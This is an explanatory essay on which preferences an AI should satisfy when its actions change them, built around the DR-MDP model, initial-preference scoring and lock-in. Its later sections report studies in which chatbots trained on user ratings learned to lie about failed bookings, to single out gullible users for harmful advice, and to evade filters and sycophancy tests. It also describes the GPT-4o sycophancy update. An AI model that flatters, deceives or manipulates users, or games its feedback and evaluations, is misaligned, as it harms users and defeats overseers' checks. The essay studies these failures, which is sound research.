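# Which preferences an AI should satisfy when its own actions change them

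## The question and a model for comparing answers

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want. Its usual methods treat what a person wants as fixed. Developers gather ratings, choices or clicks, fit a scoring rule to them, and train the system to score well. But people change their minds, and a system that talks with someone every day, or picks what they read, can be one of the causes. When it is, "satisfy this person's preferences" no longer specifies a single goal. Someone has to decide which preferences count: the ones the person had before they used the system, the ones they have now, the ones they will end up with, or perhaps some they never hold.

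*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a woman named Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her some fast food.

"Do what she prefers" doesn't settle this. If the assistant refuses, it follows a wish that Alice has since withdrawn, but if it orders the food, it breaks an instruction that she gave for exactly this occasion. A rule like "follow the latest instruction" doesn't settle it either, because the earlier instruction was about the later one. Nor is it clear that Alice is simply weak-willed and that her earlier self knows best. Her health may have improved, or she may have decided that the diet isn't worth what she gives up for it. Her case is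 less clear than most of those in the economics of self-control. As Carroll and colleagues point out, economists writing on that subject, beginning with Thomas Schelling in the 1970s, mostly took cases where it is clear which course of action is the good one.

So far the assistant has only waited for orders. Now suppose its developers trained it to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it found that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. By that measure, soothing her is the best thing to do. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt, and she is truly content and endorses what the assistant did. At the start, she might have found this outcome horrifying and called it manipulation. Both judgments are sincere, but the assistant helped create the preferences behind the later one. This makes the problem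 different from the more familiar one of combining many people's preferences. A voting rule can usually take the voters as given, whereas here the assistant's actions partly determine which preferences there are to combine.

Philosophers and economists worried about changing preferences long before anyone built such an assistant, though many economists avoided the subject. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that assuming differences in tastes had never explained any significant behaviour. Ignoring those differences may be a reasonable working rule for studying the price of bread, but it is a poor one for designing a product that affects people's tastes.

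Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, called for a research field, "Preference Science", to study how AI systems change what people want. Their main case is the recommender system, which picks songs, videos or posts for a user based on past behaviour. People act on what they like, but they also come to like what they have been doing, so a system that steers clicks can also change tastes, and it then learns from the tastes it has changed. Franklin and colleagues conclude that aligning an AI with human preferences is futile unless designers acknowledge that the AI can change those preferences. "Futile" seems too strong for a tool that someone opens twice a year, but about right for a daily companion. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes fixed targets still in use, both in methods that train towards one set of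 values and in personalized assistants that take the user's currently inferred preferences as the goal.

### A model in which the person can change

A *reward function* assigns a number to each of the AI's actions for how much the person values it. A *policy* is the AI's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which the AI's objective adds up rewards, and a *myopic* system has a horizon of one step. With a horizon of ten, the best policy has the highest expected total reward over ten steps.

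The standard model of step-by-step decisions, the Markov decision process or MDP, has a single reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues extend it to the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, which has these parts:

- a set $S$ of states of the world;
- a set $A$ of actions open to the AI;
- a set $\Theta$ of conditions the person can be in, each condition $\theta$ with its own reward function $R_\theta$;
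- a transition rule $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ takes the world from $s$ to $s'$ *and* the person from $\theta$ to $\theta'$.

In Alice's case, $\theta$ is "worried" or "soothed", and the assistant's soothing moves her from one to the other. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which $\Theta$ has only one member.

With several reward functions around, a single action gets several numbers. Worried Alice scores the fast-food order low and soothed Alice scores it high. An objective that adds up rewards therefore has a gap in it:

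$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{?}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $H$ is the horizon and $t$ counts the steps. Many of the proposed answers fill in the question mark. *Initial-preference scoring* uses the person's initial reward function at every step. *Current-preference scoring* uses the one they have at that step. A designer could also judge every step by the one they have at the end. Other objectives use preferences that the person never comes to hold, or constrain how the AI may change the person's preferences.

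The model also needs a definition of influence, and influence has to be relative to something, since people change anyway. Carroll and colleagues compare against the *inaction policy*, under which the AI always does nothing. The course the person's preferences would take under inaction is the *no-AI baseline*. It is a probability distribution over possible courses, because nobody's future tastes are certain. A policy *influences* the person if it produces a different distribution:

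$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{inaction}})$$

An objective has an *influence incentive* if every policy that maximizes it influences the person. If even one maximizing policy leaves the person's preferences on their baseline course, the objective has no influence incentive.

This definition is wide. If an objective rewards an AI for acting as randomly as possible, and random behaviour happens to shift its user's tastes, the objective has an influence incentive even though it never refers to the user. Under some earlier definitions, this would be a side effect, and only cases where changing the person is a means to a higher score would count as incentives. Carroll and colleagues choose the wider sense because they doubt that accidental shifts are generally harmless. Influence in this sense isn't necessarily wrong, since a tutor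 or therapy chatbot would be of little use if it left its user exactly as inaction would have. It is also hard in practice to say what "doing nothing" means for a system such as a news feed, which has to show something. The definitions assume that an inaction policy exists.

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have under some policy. Each reward function scores every step, including those at which the person is in some other condition. Preferences can change without creating ambiguity. Suppose a person scores inaction 5 and interference 0 in one condition, and 25 and 20 in another. Leaving the person alone is best by both reward functions.

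### Bob and the conspiracy feed

The running example comes from Carroll and colleagues too. At every step a feed either exposes Bob to conspiracy theories or does nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and a step of inaction returns him to his earlier views. Bob begins unconverted. His two reward functions are:

| Who judges | Feed does nothing | Feed shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
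| Unconverted Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

The preference in each row applies regardless of Bob's condition when the feed acts. Unconverted Bob wants no conspiracy content, even at times when he would be a believer, and converted Bob always wants it, even at times when he would have stopped believing.

If the feed runs for ten steps and shows conspiracy content at $k$ of them, unconverted Bob scores the whole run at $10(10-k) - 100k = 100 - 110k$, and converted Bob scores it at $-100(10-k) + 100k = -1000 + 200k$. The first score is highest at $k = 0$ and the second at $k = 10$, so no policy is best by both scores, and the case is normatively ambiguous. Showing conspiracy content at half the steps ($k = 5$) scores −450 for unconverted Bob and 0 for converted Bob, far below their highest possible scores of 100 and 1000.

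The ambiguity remains under any change to the numbers that leaves the two Bobs ranking the two actions in opposite orders. The sizes of the numbers matter once an objective adds one Bob's numbers to the other's. Each extra conspiracy item is 110 worse for unconverted Bob and 200 better for converted Bob, but to conclude that the gain outweighs the loss, we have to assume that both Bobs measure in the same unit. Philosophers and economists dispute that assumption.

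Carroll and colleagues defend their figures as what Bob might plausibly report if asked in each condition. They also consider the objection that if Bob dreads conversion, he should score it much lower than −100, and lower still the longer the feed will run. They reply that if unconverted Bob may make his scores more extreme to get his way, converted Bob may do the same, and the escalation would never end. This reply seems right, but it rules out only one way of repairing the numbers and leaves open whether 100 for one Bob means the same as 100 for the other.

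### Why not put the preferences into the state?

A reader who knows some decision theory may suspect that the two reward functions are an artefact of how the state is described. An umbrella is worth more in the rain than in the sun, but a modeller can capture this with one reward function by including the weather in the state. Similarly, the state could record whether Bob is converted, and a single reward function could take this into account.

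To write that function, the modeller has to assign a number to "the feed shows conspiracy content to unconverted Bob". The obvious choice is −100, the value Bob gives it at the time. A modeller who fills in every entry this way has chosen current-preference scoring, one of several possible rules, without saying so. Converted Bob would give the same entry 100. With two judges, two conditions Bob may be in and two actions, there are eight judgements to record, but a single reward function of Bob's condition and the feed's action can hold only four. The missing four include what unconverted Bob thinks about how the feed treats him after his conversion, which is much of what makes the example troubling.

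Alternatively, the modeller can leave the entries open until someone decides how to fill them, but then enlarging the state has settled nothing. Conversion differs from rain in this respect because it changes who is doing the evaluating, whereas rain changes only what an umbrella does for its owner.

The objection is correct about the mathematics. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any objective on a DR-MDP there is an ordinary MDP with the same best policies. In this MDP, each state contains the complete history of the interaction so far. The reward is zero at every step before the last, and at the last step it equals the value of the whole history under the chosen objective. But because this construction can put any objective into the one-reward format, it gives no reason to choose one over another. The DR-MDP has the modest advantage of showing all eight judgements while people argue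 about which should count.

### What counts as a preference

"Preference" has a broad sense here. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning technique would output if someone ran it on that person now. Such techniques learn from choices, ratings and clicks, which reflect much besides settled values. The techniques may infer that people "prefer" clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. So $\theta$ stands for the person's whole *cognitive state*, meaning anything about them that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions, including beliefs and emotions. Franklin and colleagues define preference almost as broadly, as any mental process, deliberate or automatic, that produces liking or disliking.

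A narrower definition of preference change would be better. Carroll and colleagues think that changes in moods, appetites and beliefs should generally not count, since a person who turns down breakfast because they have just eaten hasn't acquired new values. But these changes are hard to separate from changes in values. When the assistant soothed Alice, it may have changed her belief that fast food would harm her, her anxiety about it, or the weight she gives to pleasure against health. All three would lead her to place the same order for a burger. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed formally that observed behaviour alone cannot reveal both what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it, so the observer has to make assumptions about what good reasoning looks like. Modelling beliefs separately doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. The designer still has to stop the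 AI from gaining by making the person's beliefs worse. One way is to score each action as the person would if their beliefs were correct, but that also requires deciding whose judgement counts.

The psychology makes a clean line look even less likely. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they weigh risks. Wording matters too, since people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. On this view, asking people what they prefer partly produces their answer.

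Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people's answers change over a short time. They asked 404 people, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 such pairs, including six that appeared in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Some participants seemed to simplify their method over time, using fewer facts about the patients. Other participants' changes looked more like noise, perhaps from tiredness or wandering attention. The rates may differ for choices about a person's own diet or news feed. But people's answers changed even though no AI system was trying to change their minds, so a change in someone's answers is, on its own, weak evidence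 that a system caused it.

The model also has no direct way to represent people's preferences about how their preferences come about, which plausibly matter to them. Franklin and colleagues call these *preference-change preferences* and distinguish them from *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what to prefer. Alice might be glad to grow relaxed about food after reading the medical evidence, but resent arriving at the same attitude because her assistant kept reassuring her. In a DR-MDP, the reward function scores actions and states of the world but does not separately score transitions between cognitive states. Alice's resentment can enter only indirectly, as a lower reward for the action "reassure" than for the action "inform". Carroll and colleagues list this among the limits of their formalism, and suggest that letting reward functions evaluate these transitions directly would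 capture more clearly what makes influence legitimate.

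## Scoring by the preferences the person started with

A designer could take a snapshot of the person's preferences on the AI's first day and go on using it from then on. In initial-preference scoring, the reward function from time zero, $R_{\theta_0}$, judges every step. If $x_t$ stands for what happens at step $t$ (the state, the AI's action and the state that follows), the best policy has the highest expected value of

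$$R_{\theta_0}(x_0) + R_{\theta_0}(x_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(x_{H-1})$$

The person's reward function may change along the way, but the sum uses only the one they started with. The proposal is attractive because it seems to leave the AI no reason to interfere with the person's preferences. An AI that earns credit for later approval can gain by making the person easier to please.

This reasoning works if Bob starts out unconverted. The best policy by his scores shows him no conspiracy content, and the feed would get no credit for how much he would enjoy that content once converted. Alice's assistant likewise gains nothing by soothing her, because the fast-food order keeps the low score she gave it while worried, even if she would later be content with it.

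### From reward tampering to reward models

Carroll and colleagues connect this objective to research on *reward tampering* by Tom Everitt and colleagues. An AI tampers with its reward when it raises its score by interfering with whatever produces the score, rather than by doing the task. A robot with access to its own scoring program could rewrite it to award more points. If the score comes from a person's feedback, the AI could raise it by influencing that person.

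One remedy in this research is to make the AI judge its plans by the reward function it has when it makes them. A plan to rewrite the scoring program then gets no credit for the scores the new program would give. But such an AI may have a reason to stop its developers from correcting its reward function, because a later version with different goals would serve its current goals poorly. Everitt and colleagues also describe an AI that plans as if its reward function will never change, and so has nothing to gain by altering or defending it. Carroll and colleagues regard this design as essentially the same as scoring by initial preferences.

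The design leaves open how often to take the snapshot. With a *fixed snapshot*, the AI uses the preferences from the start of the run until the end. With a *refreshed snapshot*, it looks up the person's preferences again at every step $t$ and takes the first action of whichever plan has the highest expected value of

$$R_{\theta_t}(x_t) + R_{\theta_t}(x_{t+1}) + \dots + R_{\theta_t}(x_{t+H-1})$$

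It then has the person's newest preferences, but it always plans as if they won't change. The formula at the start of this section describes the fixed version.

Some common training methods in effect score an AI by the user's initial preferences, though their designers rarely had this question in mind. In reward modelling, as Jan Leike and colleagues described it in 2018, developers first learn a reward function from a user's feedback and then train the AI by trial and error to maximize it. If the user gives all the feedback before the AI has affected them, this training maximizes $R_{\theta_0}$. The same is true of a system that interviews its user about what they want and then trains on long simulated conversations. It is also true of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from watching someone act, as long as demonstrating a task doesn't change what the person wants.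 Carroll and colleagues add a method that infers preferences from the state in which the AI finds the world, on the theory that people have already arranged things to suit themselves. The result may not match their preferences at any one time, since they may have made those arrangements at different times and for conflicting reasons.

Real systems fit this approach only loosely. Developers usually pool feedback from many people over a long period, and the resulting reward function may not match any one person's preferences at any time. It is still a single fixed function, though, so it has the problems of a snapshot, and its trade-offs between different people, and between the same person at different times, are accidental. The length of the interaction matters more than the pooling. When a system optimizes a single reply, preferences have little time to change, so the problems with snapshots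 mostly concern systems that developers train to plan over many exchanges.

### Lock-in

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the feed starts. Every step is then scored by his preferences as a conspiracy theorist, so the best policy always shows him conspiracy content. If the feed had done nothing, Bob would have returned to his earlier views after one step. The feed therefore influences him by keeping his views the same, in the sense that they differ from what they would have been without the AI.

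Carroll and colleagues then add a small chance that Bob stops believing despite the feed, as he might after a week without his phone. He then wants no more conspiracy content, but the feed still goes by the snapshot, so it shows him another item and he becomes a believer again. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*, which means that a system keeps a person's preferences fixed, or goes on acting on them after the person has changed their mind. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", which writers on the long-term future use for advanced AI fixing the values of whole societies rather than those of one person.

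Retraining the feed from time to time on new feedback might help little, because the developers would be asking converted Bob, who would tell them what he told them before. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Bob loses his converted preferences by chance at one step in a hundred and the feed reconverts him at the next. He is then unconverted about 1 per cent of the time, so each new round of feedback has about a 1 per cent chance of catching him unconverted. With monthly retraining, he would wait more than eight years on average for that to happen. If the snapshot were refreshed at every step, the feed would stop reconverting him the first time he changed his mind, but it would not help him change it.

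Lock-in can happen even when the content isn't sinister. Suppose developers learn a personal reward model for a new therapy client and train a chatbot to maximize it over long conversations. If the client arrives believing in some unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would eventually have questioned them. People often go to therapy because they want to change, but this chatbot gets no reward for changing him in ways he didn't already value on the first day.

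Part of this problem arises when the snapshot leaves out how Alice's preferences depend on her circumstances, and a more detailed snapshot would avoid it. If the state of the world includes Alice's health, her initial reward function can score a burger low while she is ill and higher once she has recovered. The assistant could then relax the diet without anyone updating the snapshot. But no snapshot can reflect a later change in how much Alice values her health compared with the pleasure of eating.

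An AI may also keep people from finding out what they like. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which a robot and a human player make soup. The player gets points for finished dishes and can also enjoy delivering onions and plates. Their taste for delivering onions is a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and their taste for delivering plates is $1-\theta$. Doing either job makes the player enjoy it more. Delivering one onion moves $\theta$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\theta)$, so a player who starts with no interest in onions, at $\theta = 0$, would be at $\tfrac{1}{2}$ after one delivery.

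Now the player walks past the onions and could easily drop one in a pot on the way back, which would help the team's score. But after trying it, the player would want to deliver more onions and fewer plates, and the original $\theta = 0$ gives onions no value of their own. A robot that maximizes the score under the initial preferences therefore blocks the player from picking up an onion.

This case shows the flaw in the argument that first made initial-preference scoring attractive. Later preferences don't count in the score, but they affect what the person does, and that affects the score. An AI that can predict this has a reason to manage the person's preferences.

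### Derek becomes a poet

An AI can manage someone's preferences without preserving them. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he will come to dislike being a poet if he becomes one. The example adapts a passage from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

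A fixed snapshot scores every outcome by the preferences Derek starts with. At the start he is ambitious and prefers the poet's life to the one he is leading, so the best policy is to encourage him until he becomes a poet and to keep encouraging him for the rest of the run. Along the way, the encouragement replaces his reward function with one that gives −10 to each step he spends as a poet, so the assistant removes the only preferences its objective considers. If the assistant had left him alone, he would have kept his ambition but still not acted on it.

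In a more contrived example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he scores this shortfall at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His AI can make him more anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. Two units scores 0 by his original preferences, so the AI makes him anxious. Once he aims for three, however, Charlie scores the same two units at −5, because he is both short of his target and worried about it. Over thirty days, his own scores add up to −150, compared with −30 if the AI had done nothing. Unlike Derek's aversion to poetry, which was a side effect of getting him to write, Charlie's anxiety is the means by which the AI gets him to drink more.

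Nothing in the objective limits how unhappy the later person can become. If poet Derek scored each step at −10,000 instead of −10, the assistant would follow the same policy, because its calculation doesn't include his score. The total also gets worse over a longer run. A hundred steps at −10 add up to −1000 by Derek's own reckoning at the time. Carroll and colleagues conclude that initial-preference scoring can be arbitrarily bad as judged by current-preference scoring. Converted Bob, who is delighted with his feed, is a good reason to think current satisfaction is a poor measure, but that doesn't show that constant misery counts for nothing, particularly when it only serves a goal the person has dropped.

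Checking Derek's preferences at every step limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. The assistant stops pushing him to be a poet once he is unhappy, but until then it plans as if he will go on wanting to be one. By the time it stops, it has already pushed him into a life he dislikes.

It is debatable whether the assistant should have left Derek alone. Carroll and colleagues label the push undesirable, but they present their labels as judgements that a reader may reject. Derek did say that happiness wasn't the point. Some people who train for years for things that make them miserable would be grateful for a coach who kept them at it. Whether Derek's assistant resembles that coach depends on whether his earlier ambition still has authority over him after he has lost it.

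### Does the earlier self still have a claim?

Parfit gave the best-known example in favour of the earlier self. A young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to who he is, and that if he loses them she should regard the man who remains as somebody else. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

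The wife may well feel that she can't. She made her promise to the young man, and only he could release her from it. The older man has the same name and memories, but on this view he has no more right to release her than a stranger would. If that is correct, what the older man wants now doesn't settle what she should do, and the same might be true of what Alice wants on the evening she asks for fast food, since she too left an instruction about her future requests.

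The story is persuasive partly because of what the nobleman wants. Giving land to poor peasants is generous, and wanting it back looks like ordinary selfishness. Suppose instead that a young reactionary makes his wife promise never to let him give anything away, and that he grows kinder with age. Few people would tell this wife to keep her promise. So the first story may show that generous aims deserve protection, more than it shows that earlier aims do. An AI that follows a snapshot of early preferences would hold both men to what they wanted when they were young, because it considers only when they held each preference.

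The nobleman also said he wanted this preference honoured even if he stopped holding it, which most people never say about most of their preferences. Parfit distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that aren't. Someone who wants to hear jazz next summer normally wants it only if they still like jazz then, so playing something else doesn't wrong them if their taste has changed. Initial-preference scoring treats every preference like the nobleman's, as if the person wanted it satisfied even after they stopped holding it.

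In the discussion from which Carroll and colleagues take their poet, Parfit imagines a desire that really was unconditional. When young, he wanted to be a poet whether or not the desire lasted, and it didn't last. Most people would say he now has no reason to write poems. Parfit uses this answer against the theory that a rational person gives equal weight to every part of their life. A defender of that theory who counts desires must either count past ones too, and conclude that he still has a reason to write poems, or admit that it matters when someone has a desire. The difficulty is worse for an AI with a fixed snapshot than for the theorist, because the AI considers only the old desire, while the theorist can weigh it against other considerations.

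Parfit also discusses a *present-aim theory*, on which people should act on the aims they have now without giving special weight to those they will have later. Carroll and colleagues call this broadly equivalent to initial-preference scoring, perhaps with continual replanning. The replanning matters because a person who acts on present aims will act on different ones next year if their aims change. The theory therefore lends some support to using a refreshed snapshot of preferences, but none to an AI that still follows last year's aims.

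Krister Bykvist argued in 2006 that no single moment's point of view should settle such choices. As Carroll and colleagues describe his position, a person should consider the people they could become and ask how each would evaluate their own life. This gives weight to the unhappy poet in Derek's case, which seems right, but also to the contented conspiracy theorist in Bob's. Carroll and colleagues object that the test relies on the judgment of future selves who may have been manipulated into being satisfied. Others would give each self a weight instead of choosing one, but they still have to decide how much weight a self produced by manipulation deserves.

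That objection gives the earlier self a better claim than it had in the debate about prudence. The nobleman's ideals faded through age and perhaps comfort, and nobody brought about the change for their own gain. It is hard to say why his first values should win just because they came first. But when an AI profits from the change, the starting preferences are also the only ones it cannot have shaped. This is a good reason to consult them about what the AI may do to someone, but a weaker reason to use them to decide what that person eats ten years later.

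Letting the snapshot record which preferences the person means to last can bring back the incentive it was supposed to remove. Alice might tell the assistant at the outset to refuse her when she is merely tempted, but to follow her new wishes if she has thought it over. Her reward function can express this only if the state contains enough information to tell which condition she is in. If it does, the assistant's score depends partly on what later Alice wants, and the assistant can raise it by changing what she wants. To remove that incentive, Alice would have to specify in advance which ways of changing her mind count as thinking it over.

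### How quickly a snapshot goes out of date

This would matter less if people's preferences hardly changed during the life of a system. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on one kind of preference, how people want AI systems to behave. In November 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries each wrote two to five sentences describing the behaviour they wanted. In September 2025, 530 of them came back. The researchers showed each person their old statement and asked whether it still reflected what they wanted, and 92 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that it did.

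They agreed even though their experience of these systems had changed a great deal. In 2023, 5.3 per cent of the 530 used chatbots daily and 19.4 per cent had never used one. By 2025, the figures were 32.3 and 2.1 per cent. Kirk and colleagues used a language model to pick out the specific wishes in the statements and grouped them. The only statistically significant increase was in the share of people asking for personalized guidance, which rose from 42.2 to 49.8 per cent.

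The 92 per cent figure probably overstates how stable the preferences were. People were looking at their own words when they answered, and it is easy to keep endorsing a general statement you wrote yourself. When the researchers let them edit the statements, 46.8 per cent did. The edits averaged 121 single-character changes, which Kirk and colleagues call small, but that is about twenty words, or a full sentence in a text of two to five sentences. People's general statements can also stay the same while their verdicts on particular cases change. In the kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues, some verdicts changed within two weeks.

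People's reported preferences also differ from their behaviour. Participants in the 2025 study talked with four chatbots side by side and said which they preferred. Their ratings and rankings, given minutes apart, matched on the favourite 68.8 per cent of the time. Their stated favourite matched their behaviour, such as which chatbot they wrote to first, only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. A stated preference that someone still endorses may therefore be a poor guide to what they will choose, on either date.

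A self-report also can't show whether a preference has lasted or a system has held it in place. Converted Bob would agree, at every retraining, that his statement still reflected what he wanted. Nothing suggests that this happened to the 530, whose everyday chatbots weren't trained to maximize their 2023 statements. But where lock-in is worst, this kind of survey would show perfect stability. The statements were also about a chatbot's manners, so the result may not carry over to diet, politics or the ambition to be a poet. And the average hides the people who changed most. The other 8 per cent, around 42 people, did not agree that their old statement still held, and a fixed snapshot would serve them worst.

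Another part of the experiment comes closer to testing a snapshot in use. Kirk and colleagues trained a chatbot for each participant on that person's own ratings from 2023, and another on everyone's pooled ratings. Participants compared these with an untuned model and one whose instructions described the user, without knowing which was which. They chose the first response from the chatbot trained on their own old ratings as the best in 31.8 per cent of trials, against 28.5 per cent for the pooled one and 22 per cent for the untuned model. After a whole conversation, they rated it 5.78 points above the untuned model on a 100-point scale, but only 1.46 above the pooled one.

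So the two-year-old ratings were still useful, but most of their usefulness didn't depend on whose ratings they were. The small personal advantage might mean that individual tastes had drifted since 2023, but it might equally mean that the participants' tastes were much alike to begin with, or that the training method picked up individual differences poorly. The study didn't include a third chatbot trained on new ratings from the same people in 2025, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

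## Chatbots trained on user approval

In theory, a system rewarded for people's approval can get more of it by changing those people. Chatbots are an obvious place to look for this effect because the companies behind them collect ratings from huge numbers of users and have commercial reasons to please them. But some of the ways a chatbot can win approval don't change what anyone wants.

When Alice asks for fast food, her assistant could respond in three ways that might each get a thumbs-up. It could tell her that she has earned a treat, which is what she hopes to hear. It could falsely convince her that fast food won't affect her health. Or it could gradually bring her to care less about her health. Flattery and easy agreement, which researchers call *sycophancy*, require no change in Alice. A false belief changes her condition $\theta$ in the DR-MDP but not her values, and she would be angry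 to learn the truth. The assistant changes her preferences in the narrower sense only if it brings her to care less about her health.

If approval training leads only to flattery, developers have a measurement problem. Alice's preferences haven't changed, but a thumbs-up measures them poorly. Better measurement won't be enough if the training changes her preferences, because someone then has to decide whether to measure the old ones or the new ones.

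### An experiment with simulated users

In 2024 developers trained chatbots mostly on ratings from paid annotators, but interest was growing in ratings from ordinary users, which cost nothing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested where this might lead. They used language models in place of real users, because repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. One model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, of four kinds:

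| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels a strong pull towards drinking, gambling, theft or the like | Encourage it |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion while asking about an issue | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |
| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking went through, or talk the user out of it |
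| Action advice | Can't decide whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that the user goes ahead |

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training. In most settings, a copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and began again with new conversations. They stopped when the ratings levelled off.

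The behaviours in the table took hold within a few rounds, though the original model had rarely done anything harmful. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. Three models from another family, the largest more than three times the size of this one, also became much more harmful after the same training.

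Most of this behavior doesn't change the user's preferences. In therapy talk and political questions, the chatbot told users what they already wanted to hear, and in booking assistance it often gave them a false belief. Action advice comes closest to preference change, because the simulated user starts out undecided and, if he takes the action, enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot therefore gains by making him easier to please, much as a feed might gain by converting Bob. But Williams and colleagues wrote the enjoyment into the simulation, and they call this part unrealistic.

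They also called these behaviours "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", because the chatbot exploits flaws in how users give ratings. They thought "tampering" fitted deeper and more lasting manipulation, such as changes to users' preferences. The chatbot's conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training on longer ones, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to make the chatbot noticeably more harmful. So the experiment hardly tested the slow persuasion that would change what someone like Alice cares about.

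### The users who could be swayed

Many real therapy clients would rather hear a difficult truth than have a chatbot encourage their addictions, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users gave good ratings to sound advice, while a "gameable" minority favoured encouragement. The chatbot received notes about each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or overdependent on it. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

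The chatbot could also use clues unrelated to gullibility. In one version, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in the users' favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage the people who liked red. When the notes and opening messages contained no clues, it picked them up from the conversation, though less accurately. Its conversations were harmful with 75 per cent of gameable users and 20 per cent of the others, so it could raise its ratings by finding people who were already gullible, without making anyone gullible.

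Average scores are a poor way to detect such a chatbot. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the version trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored the same as the original model. The test questions contained none of the clues that set off the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm by adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. This had little effect, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data. In therapy conversations, the chatbot scored better on the standard tests but still behaved harmfully, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

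The results were better when another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations before training. None of the four versions of this filter was clearly best. In booking assistance, the filter could stop the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. This happened even though the filter's instructions gave hidden errors as an example of deception. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

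Reading the chatbot's reasoning wouldn't reliably have exposed the problem either. When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer who searched the reasoning for bad intentions would usually have found none. The written reasoning also may not reflect how the chatbot arrived at the advice.

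These results all come from simulated users. Williams and colleagues argue that the 2 per cent result makes realism less important, since a chatbot could learn to give harmful replies even if only a few real users rewarded them. This is a good response to the objection that most people aren't like the simulated users. But it doesn't show how many real users are like them, or how often a company's other training would outweigh those users' feedback.

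### The GPT-4o update

A real case followed on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

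OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the combined changes in the update had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user ratings had probably made the shift larger, since they can favour agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI therefore treats user ratings as a likely contributor, but its account doesn't isolate them as the cause.

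OpenAI also relied too much on user approval when it decided to release the update. Its routine tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it sided with the users. It later said this was the wrong decision. The company had used the same kind of evidence to train the model and to check it, so the check was likely to miss flaws that the training had introduced.

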